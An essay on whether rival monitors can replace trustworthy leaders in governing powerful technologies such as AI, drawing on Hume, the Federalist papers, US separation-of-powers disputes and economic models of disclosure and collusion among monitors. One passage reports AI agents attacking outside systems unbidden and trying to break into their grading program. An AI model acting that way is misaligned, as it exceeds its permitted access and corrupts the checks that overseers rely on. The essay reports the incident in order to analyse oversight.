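# Can competing monitors substitute for trustworthy actors in governing powerful technologies?

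## The question and the ideas it needs

Checks and balances are arrangements in which people with power restrain one another. Most readers know them from constitutions, especially the American one. James Madison defended it in Federalist No. 51 (1788) by arguing that the ambition of some officials would restrain the ambition of others. Auditors check company accounts and inspectors visit power stations for much the same reason, even though the people in charge may well be honest.

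Suppose a company is building a powerful technology that could do great harm in careless or greedy hands. Outsiders cannot see the motives of the people who run it, and the company's assurances help little, since a reckless company would offer the same ones. A government that wants to reduce the danger can look for better people to run the company or better monitors to watch it, and it will probably want some of both. How it should divide its effort depends on how far monitoring can substitute for good character.

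A monitor is a person or body that checks another's conduct and reports or acts on what it finds. A trustworthy actor behaves well even when no one is watching and misbehaving would benefit them. A shop assistant who leaves the till alone only while the camera is running is not trustworthy in this sense, and the trustworthiness of one who has only ever minded an empty till is untested, because there was nothing to steal. A clean record under close watch is therefore rather weak evidence of trustworthiness.

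### Principals and agents

Economists call the general version of this difficulty the principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act for them, but the agent has separate interests and usually knows more about the job. For example, a driver brings a squeaking car to a garage, and the mechanic says the brakes need replacing. The driver can't judge whether this is true and may never find out, because the car will stop properly afterwards whether or not the old brakes were worn.

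The driver does have some protection. A friend may know an honest mechanic. A garage across the road may give a second opinion, and if it wants the driver's business, it has good reason to say that the first garage is padding the bill. The first garage may also display a certificate from an inspection firm, which is some evidence of honesty, though the garage chose the firm and pays its fees. All of these checks take time or money, and the driver will still pay for some needless repairs. Economists count both the checking and the remaining losses as agency costs.

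People who live with a dangerous technology are in a worse position than the driver, who can at least go elsewhere. They never hired the company that builds the technology, so they cannot dismiss it, and they may have no way to punish it.

### Hume's knave principle

The classic argument for watchers comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he cited what he called an established maxim among political writers, that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. The constitution should then make it in the knave's interest to serve the public. Otherwise, citizens have only their rulers' good will to protect them, which Hume considered no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, later borrowed the phrase about knaves from Hume.

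Hume did not believe that most people are knaves. He remarked that it was strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact", and he offered two explanations. The first is that people acting alone are kept fairly honest by honour, because they care what others think of them. In a party or faction, their colleagues will approve of whatever helps the group, and they soon learn to ignore the complaints of opponents. The second is that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest moves fifty-one members out of a hundred, the assembly acts as though the forty-nine honest members were not there.

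The knave principle is thus a rule for design. An architect who puts in fire doors is not predicting a fire. The designer of an office does not know who will hold it in thirty years, and a safeguard against a knave costs little if the holder turns out to be decent, while its absence may cost a great deal if the holder does not. (Whether the safeguard really is cheap is something the defenders of trustworthy actors dispute.)

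Hume's point about honour applies easily to a company, since colleagues in a firm also approve of what helps the firm. His point about majorities suits a board of directors better than a company under one dominant founder. At the end of the essay, he noted that a monarch's power lies in a single person, and that monarchs differ in ambition and ability, so the same amount of power may be too great for one and too little for another. Assemblies are steadier because their members' qualities average out. By that reasoning, a company that one person controls is harder to balance with fixed rules, and that person's character matters more.

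Hume's remedy was to look at the separate interest of each body in a government and ask whether the division of power turns that interest towards the public good. In his own example, the House of Commons controlled the money and could have stripped the Crown of its powers one at a time by attaching conditions to every grant, and no other body was strong enough to prevent this. Hume thought the Commons held back because the Crown had many offices to give away, and members who wanted them sided with it, "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". He accepted that critics would call such influence corruption, but argued that some degree of it was necessary. So even in the essay that gave the knave principle its best-known form, the balance depended on patronage and partly on the good character of some members.

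### Opposed monitors and hired monitors

"Competing monitors" can mean either of two arrangements. An opposed monitor gains when it exposes or blocks the party it watches. For example, an opposition party in a parliament may win the next election if it uncovers a minister's misconduct. A hired monitor competes with other monitors for a client, and that client is the party it watches, which chooses and pays it. The six AI companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire external safety auditors, which are monitors of this second kind, by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

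Competition works differently in the two cases. The opposition party competes with the minister, so stronger competition makes it look harder for misconduct. Audit firms compete with one another for the company's business. They may compete by being thorough, if the company needs a certificate that sceptical customers will believe, or by being agreeable, if any certificate will do. The example of parliaments therefore does not show that rivalry would keep power honest in a market for audits until somebody shows that auditors have a comparable reason to find fault. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised this difficulty by asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in how people answer.

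Many monitors fit neither description. A government inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing directly from finding a fault, and the inspected firm did not choose the inspector. The evaluators that test AI models, or examine a developer's claims about safety, are even harder to classify. The AI company Anthropic has suggested one of them, METR, as an outside evaluator. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics object to the financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Olson also describes a wider pattern in which safety organisations employ former staff of the AI companies and accept free use of the companies' models for analysis. Checking for a direct fee is therefore not enough to establish whether a monitor is independent, although these ties do not prove that an evaluator will be lenient with a company.

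### Full and partial substitution

Monitors can replace good character completely or only in part, and a little algebra makes the difference exact. Let *G* be what a company would gain by breaking a safety rule, *p* the chance that monitors catch it, and *L* the loss it then suffers. A company that cares for nothing but its own interest will keep the rule when

*pL* ≥ *G*.

Most people also have scruples. Let *h* be the largest gain that the people in charge would give up rather than break the rule. They will keep it when

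*pL* + *h* ≥ *G*.

Full substitution means that *pL* is at least as large as *G* for every temptation that matters, so *h* can be zero and the company's character makes no difference. Partial substitution means that monitors reduce the scruple the company needs from *G* to *G* − *pL*. Suppose that skipping a safety test would save a company $100 million, and that it faces a 30% chance of detection and a $200 million penalty if caught. The expected penalty is $60 million, so the company's scruples have to be strong enough to outweigh the remaining $40 million. If better monitors raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty rises to $100 million, and even a company with no scruples will run the test.

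Full substitution is a demanding standard because it has to hold even for temptations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A company also cannot lose more than it has, so if an accident could do damage worth many times the company's value, no fine can make the company bear the whole risk. Monitors then need the power to stop the dangerous act beforehand. The chance of detection depends on how honestly and competently the monitors work. They face temptations too, so they may need some of the scruple that the company no longer needs. The sum also treats *h* as fixed, although surveillance may change how people behave of their own accord.

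Partial substitution is much easier to achieve, and it is probably what most designers of institutions have in mind, even when they quote Hume. Monitors can also help a trustworthy company show that it deserves trust, which the algebra leaves out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made roughly this case for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would, among other things, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. A company that means what it promises loses little from such access, because it has less to hide than one that does not.

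### Three positions, and why AI makes the choice pressing

Some people would rely on rival monitors. They think that dividing power well among people with opposing interests can keep dangerous conduct in check, whoever is in charge. Others would rely on trustworthy actors because they think monitors see too little or see it too late, so safety ultimately depends on the character of the people who make the decisions. A third group would rely on private monitors backed by public authority. They think private experts can do the checking as long as a government decides who may do it and enforces the result.

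All three appear in the debate about AI, sometimes in the work of one person. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. This is close to the case for trustworthy actors, but the essay also proposes a law requiring testing and auditing. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

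The question is urgent in part because of what developers themselves have said. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The company also told investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes that statement alongside the company's $1.5 trillion market valuation. A developer in that position has much to gain from continuing, and its own staff may not know exactly what they are releasing.

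The danger became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was harmed, and the economic damage was small. According to Basu's summary of a New York Times report, OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report is more relevant to the choice between trustworthy actors and monitors, because employees had seen a problem that the public had no way to see.

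Motives are just as hard to judge. According to Olson, when Amodei called for slower development, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the measures "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both can be true, and when a step serves both conscience and profit, seeing someone take it does not show outsiders which they would put first if the two conflicted. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, concluded that readers should take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Amodei had already partly agreed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he named AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments and said that their governance deserved "a lot of scrutiny" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

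Finding someone to do the scrutinising is harder. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and the people who understand the systems best have often worked for the companies that make them. Olson reported that by September 2026 several people with connections in Washington were thinking of setting up their own evaluation organisations. Who paid these organisations and who could dismiss them would determine whether they were opposed monitors, hired ones or something in between.

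## How constitutional checks and balances are meant to work

Rival branches of government are the best-known example of opposed monitors. The classic account of why they should restrain one another comes from essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788, under the shared name Publius, to persuade New York to ratify the American Constitution. Madison probably wrote the ones on how the branches would check each other. (Hamilton also claimed No. 51, but Founders Online's *The Federalist No. 51* considers Madison's claim stronger, partly because several sentences closely match his earlier writing.) The essays were advocacy, and they predicted how an untried government would behave.

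### Why written limits fail

Several American state constitutions already had clauses assigning powers to each branch. In *The Federalist 48*, Madison called such clauses "parchment barriers" and argued that experience had shown their weakness. He worried most about the legislature. Its powers had vague limits, so it could hide an encroachment in a complicated law, whereas a governor or judge who overreached would soon be exposed. The legislature also controlled the money, including other officials' pay.

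Madison offered two states as evidence. One was Virginia, whose constitution required the three branches to be separate and distinct. Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that the legislature nevertheless decided cases that belonged to the courts and routinely directed the executive. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, and some also depended on it to stay in office, so they were unlikely to resist. Jefferson took no comfort in the legislature's size, writing that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one."

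Pennsylvania set up a monitor called the council of censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to find out whether the branches had kept to the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public to consider, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Members from both sides of the council accepted most of these facts. But the council convened only every seven years, and it could recommend repealing a law but not strike it down.

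Madison was an advocate who picked his own two examples, so they do not prove a general rule. He was also rather forgiving of Pennsylvania's executive, whose breaches he blamed largely on the war and on the legislature's wishes. Still, the cases show that a written limit needs somebody with the means to enforce it. Madison concluded that the branches should overlap a little, so that each has some control over the others. The president's veto, for example, gives the executive a share of the lawmaking power.

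### The argument of Federalist No. 51

Madison began Federalist No. 51 by arguing that each branch should have "a will of its own", because people who owe their posts to another branch will be slow to oppose it. Members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to elect the members of every branch, including judges, through entirely separate channels.

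Madison made an exception for judges. They need unusual qualifications, so the method of choosing them should above all select for these. They also hold office permanently, which he expected to end any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. The exception suggests that appointment by a rival does the most harm when the rival can later dismiss the person or refuse to reappoint them.

Salaries present the same problem. Madison argued that if the legislature controlled the pay of the president or the judges, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". A promised increase can influence a judge, as can a threatened cut, and Madison had wanted the Constitutional Convention to prohibit both. The Convention voted six to two to allow increases. Madison told the Virginia ratifying convention on 20 June 1788 that judges might serve for decades while their work grew, and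 a fixed salary could lose almost all its value. A president serves a short term, so the Constitution could prohibit both increases and cuts during that term.

Independence makes resistance possible but does not ensure it. Madison thought the main safeguard was to give the members of each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers, such as vetoing a bill, refusing money or rejecting a nominee. The motives are what officeholders gain by using those powers. A senator's importance depends on the Senate's, so vanity alone should lead the senator to defend the Senate's powers. Madison was applying Hume's knave principle, and this reasoning explains the essay's most famous sentence, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

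Madison wanted each branch's defences to match the danger it faced, rather than to be equal. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he favoured splitting it into two houses, elected by different methods, and strengthening the executive.

Madison called dependence on the people "the primary control on the government". Voters can remove officials who abuse their power. The checks between branches are "auxiliary precautions" for when elections are not enough. He said only that experience had shown the need for them, but elections have clear limits. They come years apart, voters see little of what officials do from day to day, and a majority may be content with an abuse that harms somebody else.

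Madison spent the rest of the essay on that last danger. One remedy would be an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, who could protect the minority. Madison thought this protection precarious, because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a large country with so many different interests that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble. He also counted on the federal and state governments to control each other. In *Federalist, no. 55*, he used similar reasoning to answer the fear that the president or the Senate would buy the loyalty of the House. He thought a corrupt bargain was improbable among people who owed their positions to such different sources. This diversity was his main protection against collusion. The Constitution also removed one of the easier ways to pay for collusion by barring members of Congress from taking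 offices that had been created, or had become better paid, during their term.

### A veto and its override

The veto shows how means and motives work together. When both houses of Congress pass a bill, the president can sign it or send it back with objections. A returned bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each house pass it again. If every member votes, an override takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so a president can block a bill with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

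Madison considered giving the president an absolute veto, which Congress could not overturn, but he worried that a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The qualified veto, which Congress can override, avoids giving the executive the last word, according to the editor's introduction to Madison's *Federalist 51*.

In 1973 Congress used the override to defend its own powers. After years of war in Vietnam and a secret bombing campaign in Cambodia, it passed the War Powers Resolution, which required presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and, in most cases, to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approved. President Richard Nixon vetoed it. The resolution would limit his freedom to command the armed forces, while members of Congress stood to lose most of their say over war if a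 president could fight indefinitely without their consent. The House overrode the veto by 284 votes to 135, only four more than it needed, and the Senate by 75 to 18.

This looks very much like ambition counteracting ambition. Dozens of House Republicans voted against a Republican president, and the override would have failed without them. But Nixon was unusually weak that autumn as the Watergate scandal grew, and the war was unpopular.

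Later presidents disputed parts of the War Powers Resolution or read it narrowly. In 2011, when American aircraft had been operating over Libya for more than 60 days, the Obama administration argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution. Courts have generally declined to settle such disputes, so part of what Congress enacted in 1973 has become another parchment barrier.

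### Six conditions for mutual checks

Madison never drew up a list of what mutual checks require, but his writings and the cases above suggest six conditions:

1. **Separate appointment.** Neither side chooses, dismisses or reappoints the people on the other. Where one side does choose, as with judges, the person chosen then has lasting security in the post.
2. **Secure pay.** Neither side can use money to punish or reward the other.
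3. **Power to block.** Each side can stop or undo some of what the other does, as well as complain about it.
4. **Motive to use it.** The people who hold that power gain by resisting misconduct, or at least lose by ignoring it.
5. **Knowledge of the other's conduct.** Each side learns what the other is doing in time to act.
6. **A final judge outside.** Somebody who belongs to neither side decides who has overstepped, and both sides accept the decision.

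Federalist No. 51 directly sets out four conditions for effective checks: separate appointment, secure pay, power and motive. The need for knowledge is clearest in No. 48, where Madison warned that a legislature could disguise its encroachments and noted that Pennsylvania's had ignored a rule requiring public bills to be printed in advance. In No. 55 he also relied on the state legislatures "either to detect or to defeat" a conspiracy in Congress, which they would have to notice before they could defeat it. The need for a final judge comes from his speech in Virginia, where he argued that a Supreme Court should decide disputes arising under the Constitution.

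American government meets these conditions imperfectly. The Supreme Court, for example, is itself a branch of government. Presidents nominate its members, the Senate confirms them, and Congress sets their number. The Court is outside most disputes between the president and Congress, but it sometimes has disputes of its own with them.

A monitor that meets most of the conditions can still fail because it lacks one. Pennsylvania's council of censors had knowledge but could not block anything. Virginia's judges had powers of their own, but the legislature controlled their pay. The number of conditions a monitor meets is therefore a misleading measure of how well it will work. Even meeting all six ensures only that each side can restrain the other. Either side may still govern badly, and a power to block bad decisions will sometimes be used to block good ones.

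### The virtue Madison still needed

Madison thought a republic needed both rival interests and good character. In Federalist No. 51, he described a policy of using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives". A week later, in No. 55, he wrote that people are depraved enough to deserve some distrust but also have qualities that deserve some confidence, and that a republic relies on those qualities more than any other form of government does. Law & Liberty's *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness* takes this passage to mean that institutions "cannot carry the whole load".

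In *The Federalist 57*, Madison argued that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to recognise the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. He gave several reasons to expect loyalty from members of the House. Voters would tend to choose people with some merit, who would feel grateful for the honour. Their pride would attach them to the system that had raised them, and they would have to live under the laws they made. But Madison thought all these safeguards would be "very insufficient" without frequent elections, which would remind members that their power would soon end and that voters would review how they had used it.

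Madison then asked what would stop the House from exempting its own members from the law. He answered that the justice of the constitution and, "above all", the vigilant spirit of the American people would prevent it. If they ever lost that spirit, he wrote, they would put up with anything except liberty. He was therefore relying on the character of the voters to preserve one of the main restraints on the House.

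At Virginia's ratifying convention, Madison said more plainly that constitutional checks depend on virtue. He complained that opponents of the Constitution assumed Congress would do all the mischief it could. He expected members to do their duty as readily as they would depart from it, a more generous assumption than that every man is a knave. He did not ask for "unlimited confidence" in them, but relied on the people having enough virtue and intelligence to choose good representatives. Without any virtue in the people, he said, "No theoretical checks—no form of Government, can render us secure."

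Madison's claim about the public's virtue is too consistent to dismiss as flattery, though he had reasons to praise the public in these passages. Critics had said the proposed House would become an oligarchy, and in Virginia he was trying to persuade elected delegates. His position was that checks and balances could replace some of the virtue that government needs, with voters supplying much of the rest.

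Looking for virtue among voters makes some sense, because a single voter gains very little by helping a scoundrel into office, while an official may gain a fortune or an army by betraying the public. But one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter also gains little by finding out which candidate is the scoundrel.

### Why officials may not defend their branch

Of the six conditions, motive has attracted the most damaging criticism. In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that branches of government act only through people, who may gain nothing from making their branch more powerful. He was disputing a common assumption among lawyers that each branch tries to increase its own power. Members of Congress mostly want to win re-election and see their preferred policies become law, and their voters care more about taxes,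 jobs and wars than about which branch made the decision.

A legislator may be content to give Congress's power away. If Congress lets the president decide something difficult, its members can share the credit when things go well and blame the president when they don't. A member who fights to keep Congress's power bears any political damage alone, while the benefit is spread over all 535 members and their successors. A president has a stronger reason to defend the power of the office because one person holds all of it.

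The criticism builds on Madison's own account, in which officials should depend on the people first and check one another second. If officials depend on voters, they will defend their branch only when voters reward them for it. Dependence on voters, the primary control, can therefore weaken the auxiliary precautions meant to back it up.

*Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that parties have largely replaced branches as the rivals in American government. A legislator from the president's party usually does better with voters when the president succeeds, and one from the other party does better when the president fails. Elections can therefore change the strength of the check without any change to the Constitution. The branches compete much as Madison hoped when different parties hold the presidency and Congress, but that competition can nearly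 disappear when one party holds both.

Parties were once mixed enough to blur this difference, and conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans often voted across party lines. The parties later sorted themselves by ideology. *Institutional Loyalties Constitutional Law* also notes that the criticism has particular force now that each party is so uniform.

A dispute in 2019 fits this account well. After Congress refused most of the money that President Donald Trump wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency to spend other funds on it. Control of spending is perhaps Congress's most valuable power, and every member had the same institutional interest in protecting it. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but only 12 of the 53 Republican senators supported the measure, and Trump vetoed it. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override his veto, 38 votes short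 of two-thirds, with only 14 Republicans voting in favor.

This outcome is common because the president's party nearly always holds more than a third of the seats in at least one house, so it can sustain any veto by voting together. An override normally requires some members of that party to put their branch or their own judgement ahead of their party, as enough did in 1973.

The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that members of Congress often defend its powers only against a president from the other party. It calls this "situational" constitutionalism and regards it as a breakdown of the separation of powers. Levinson and Pildes were more interested in working with party rivalry. One of their suggestions was to give the opposition, which already has a motive to investigate, more power to do so when a single party controls the government. In Germany, for example, a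 quarter of the members of the Bundestag can require it to set up a committee of inquiry.

### How the checks have held

Defenders of the American system can reply that rivalry between parties also serves as a check. The party opposing the president has controlled at least one house of Congress for well over half the time since 1969, and it has every reason to look for misconduct. But it also has a reason to allege misconduct that didn't occur, and because voters know this, they may ignore an accurate accusation from the other party.

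Parties are also less united than the criticism suggests. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to fights within parties. These fights can strengthen a check or weaken it. Dissenting Republicans made the 1973 override possible. Divided government later gave House Democrats the power to impeach Trump, but Balkinization's *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) points out that disagreements among them delayed the inquiry by many months and narrowed the eventual charges.

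In 2025 and 2026, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, the conditions that Levinson and Pildes considered most dangerous. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The dismissals deprived Congress of some of its best sources of information about the executive. Senior senators from both parties asked for an explanation, but Congress did not force him to reverse the decision. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors.

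The minority party did keep one strong power, the ability to block most legislation. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and in the autumn of 2025 the Democrats withheld theirs from a spending bill because they wanted an extension of health-insurance subsidies. Much of the government closed for 43 days, but the Democrats did not get the extension. Blocking bills was also of little use against a president who acted without new legislation.

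Some scholars look for deeper causes than party discipline. Stephen Skowronek's *The Adaptability Paradox* (2025) examines how widening political inclusion has affected the Constitution's ability to adapt. Smith's *The New American Adaptability Paradigm* responded to the book in a March 2026 symposium.

The courts provided the clearest check on the president in this period. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, but in 2025 Trump imposed sweeping ones under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. That October the Senate voted, with a few Republicans in support, to end several of them. The Republican majority in the House had already adopted a rule that kept such measures from a vote until the following year. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 law did not authorise the tariffs, with two of Trump's three appointees in the majority. Madison predicted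 such independence when he said that permanent tenure would free judges from the people who chose them, although one case cannot show that tenure usually has this effect.

The Court could rule only because small importers and several states, not Congress, had sued. The importers had an obvious motive, since they were paying the tariffs. By the time the plaintiffs won, American importers had paid well over $100 billion.

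## The case for relying on rival monitors

Importers sued over the 2025 tariffs, and they did not have to be public-spirited to do so. Advocates of rival monitors want more arrangements like this, in which people restrain the powerful for their own reasons. They don't deny that good people exist, but they doubt that anyone can reliably identify them or keep finding good replacements when they leave.

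### Why good character is not enough

Choosing good people for powerful jobs is hard because candidates know what the selectors hope to see. The more power a job carries, the more reason a ruthless person has to apply, and to hide that ruthlessness until the appointment is secure. Past conduct is some evidence of character, but it mostly shows how the person behaved with less power than the job brings.

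Selecting a trustworthy leader also doesn't ensure that the next one will be trustworthy. If selectors are right nine times out of ten, the chance that five leaders in a row are trustworthy is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and for ten in a row it is about 35%. One bad leader may do harm that a good successor cannot undo, or prevent a good successor from taking over. An institution that is safe only under trustworthy leaders will therefore probably fail if it lasts long enough.

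Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future* by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, draws a lesson for designers from this. The book argues that political philosophers took centuries to get from asking who should rule to asking whether there had to be a ruler. The framers of the American Constitution wanted to avoid tyranny rather than build the best possible government, and they accepted a slower and less efficient government to do so.

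### What an extra monitor adds

A company without scruples keeps a rule when the expected penalty, *pL*, is at least as large as the gain, *G*. One way to raise the chance of detection is to find a better monitor. Another is to add more monitors of the same quality. If *n* monitors work independently and each catches a violation with probability *p*, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one catches it is

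1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a violation gains a company 10 but carries a penalty of 20 if anyone catches it, and each monitor has an independent 40% chance of doing so. With one monitor, the expected penalty is 8, which is less than the gain. A second monitor raises the chance of detection to 64% and the expected penalty to 12.8, enough to deter the violation. With three monitors, the figures are 78.4% and 15.7. Several monitors can therefore deter a violation even though each one misses more violations than it catches, which makes the scheme attractive to anyone who doubts that a really good monitor is available.

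The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the monitors detect violations independently. Three monitors that run the same test, or all rely on documents the company selects, will tend to miss the same violations. If they miss exactly the same ones, the chance of detection stays at 0.4 and the expected penalty at 8. The violation is then profitable again, even though the public is supporting three monitors instead of one.

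Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of all violations are undetectable by any monitor, and each monitor catches 80% of the rest. Each one still catches 40% of all violations. But however many monitors there are, the chance of detection never quite reaches 50%, and the expected penalty never quite reaches 10.

| Number of monitors | Expected penalty if they are independent | Expected penalty if half of violations are invisible to all | Expected penalty if they all miss the same things |
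|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Even the middle case is optimistic, because it assumes the company breaks rules at random. A company that knows what the monitors miss will choose violations they won't detect, so its expected penalty is zero. A designer may therefore gain more from one monitor who looks somewhere new than from several who look harder in the usual place.

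Extra monitors can also make one another less careful. If each of the three relaxes because the other two are watching, and its chance of catching a violation falls from 40% to 20%, the combined chance is 0.488 and the expected penalty is 9.8, so the violation is worth committing. More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly accuses an innocent company 5% of the time, the company faces a 14% chance of at least one false accusation. Somebody has to separate the sound accusations from the bad ones, which is the job of Madison's final judge.

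### When rivals bring out the truth

A monitor who finds something must also report it, and whoever makes the decision must know which report to believe. Defenders of adversarial trials have long said that rivalry helps here, because each side will reveal what the other would rather hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) modeled this idea mathematically in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they show.

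Competition may be unnecessary, because a sceptical regulator can learn the truth from one interested party. Suppose companies have safety scores between 0 and 100, and each wants the regulator to think well of it. If the regulator took silence to mean an average score of 50, every company with a higher score would publish. Silence would then imply a score between 0 and 50, so the regulator would read it as 25, and every company above 25 would publish. The same reasoning repeats until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

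A regulator can learn from a company's silence only if it knows what evidence exists, understands what the company wants, and assumes the worst when the company withholds that evidence. A regulator who has never heard of a test won't notice that the results are missing. A competitor can make up for this if it has the same evidence and gains when the company looks bad, because it will publish the low score and the regulator only has to read it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need to be well informed or strategically sophisticated. Competition generally won't protect a naive decision-maker when those interests are more aligned. For example, two companies that both want lenient rules may both keep quiet about the same danger.

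The result for naive decision-makers therefore depends on rivals who want opposite outcomes and have evidence that outsiders can verify. It also assumes that these rivals lose nothing by speaking up. Later economists have relaxed some of these assumptions and found mixed support for competition.

*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed rivals who want opposite decisions and each send a report to a decision-maker. Either can lie, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. In some equilibria the decision-maker learns the whole truth, but only by holding odd beliefs, such as that a rival who sends an unexpected report has deliberately damaged their own case. Under more sensible beliefs, each rival sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. A decision-maker who receives conflicting reports knows that at least one is false but cannot always work out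 which, and so sometimes makes the wrong choice. A regulator hearing a developer and its critics argue about the risks of a new AI model could easily end up in this position.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, also assume that parties can't lie. But in their model each party has different evidence, or none, and may face a cost for disclosing or concealing it. With neither cost, adding a second party doesn't change what the first discloses. If concealment is costly, each party discloses more when it expects the other to disclose more, and an extra party always helps the decision-maker. If disclosure is costly, each party discloses less when it expects more from the other, so the decision-maker can be worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two want opposite things.

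A party may have to pay lawyers to prepare a mildly helpful document. If it stays silent, the decision-maker will think its case is weaker than it is. But the party expects the other side's evidence to pull the decision-maker back towards the truth on average, so it may as well save the fees. The effect is reversed when concealment is costly. A party that hides bad evidence is paying to make its case look stronger than it is, and it expects the other side's evidence to correct that impression, so hiding is worth less.

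This gives governments a fairly practical way to make rivalry work better, which is to punish concealment until hiding evidence costs more than producing it. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the American road-safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. (The long delay suggests that the threat of punishment had not been very frightening.)

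### The price of silence

A monitor that has found a violation can also sell its silence. Suppose the public pays a reward of 4 to each monitor that proves the violation in the earlier example, which gained the company 10. A single monitor with proof will keep quiet for anything over 4, which leaves the company with a profit of nearly 6. If three monitors have proof, the company must bribe all of them, because any one could expose it. The bribes then total more than 12, which is less than the penalty of 20 but more than the company gained, so a company that expected all three to find out would not have committed the violation.

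A little honesty among the monitors also helps a great deal. If each of the three has only an independent one-in-five chance of refusing every bribe, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The company may not know which one will refuse until it has offered the bribe and exposed itself. Relying on rival monitors therefore still requires some good character, but the public can manage with less of it in each person.

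This protection disappears if the monitors bargain as a group. Three monitors with the same owner, or three who have agreed to split the proceeds, can sell their silence in a single deal. The prospect of a job can also act as a bribe, since a monitor who hopes to work for the company may go easy on it even if no one makes an offer.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing up a regulator's work can make bribery harder even when every regulator is out for personal gain. In their model, each regulator learns something different about the firm, which weakens a corrupt regulator's bargaining position. For example, suppose regulator A's silence is worth 6 to the firm if regulator B has found nothing, but only 2 if B has found something, because the firm is then in trouble anyway. A single regulator doing both jobs would know when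 to charge 6, but regulator A does not know what B has found and can be sure of a deal only by asking for 2. The government can then keep A honest with a reward of slightly more than 2, whereas the single regulator would have needed more than 6.

The result assumes that regulators make "safe" offers, meaning offers that the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to take a risk might instead ask for 6, which the firm would accept only in some circumstances. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that the model also relies on barriers that stop the regulators from learning what each other knows. If two regulators share their information, they are equivalent to one regulator for this purpose. This creates a conflict for a designer, because monitors who share information are also better at detecting a violation that each can see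 only in part.

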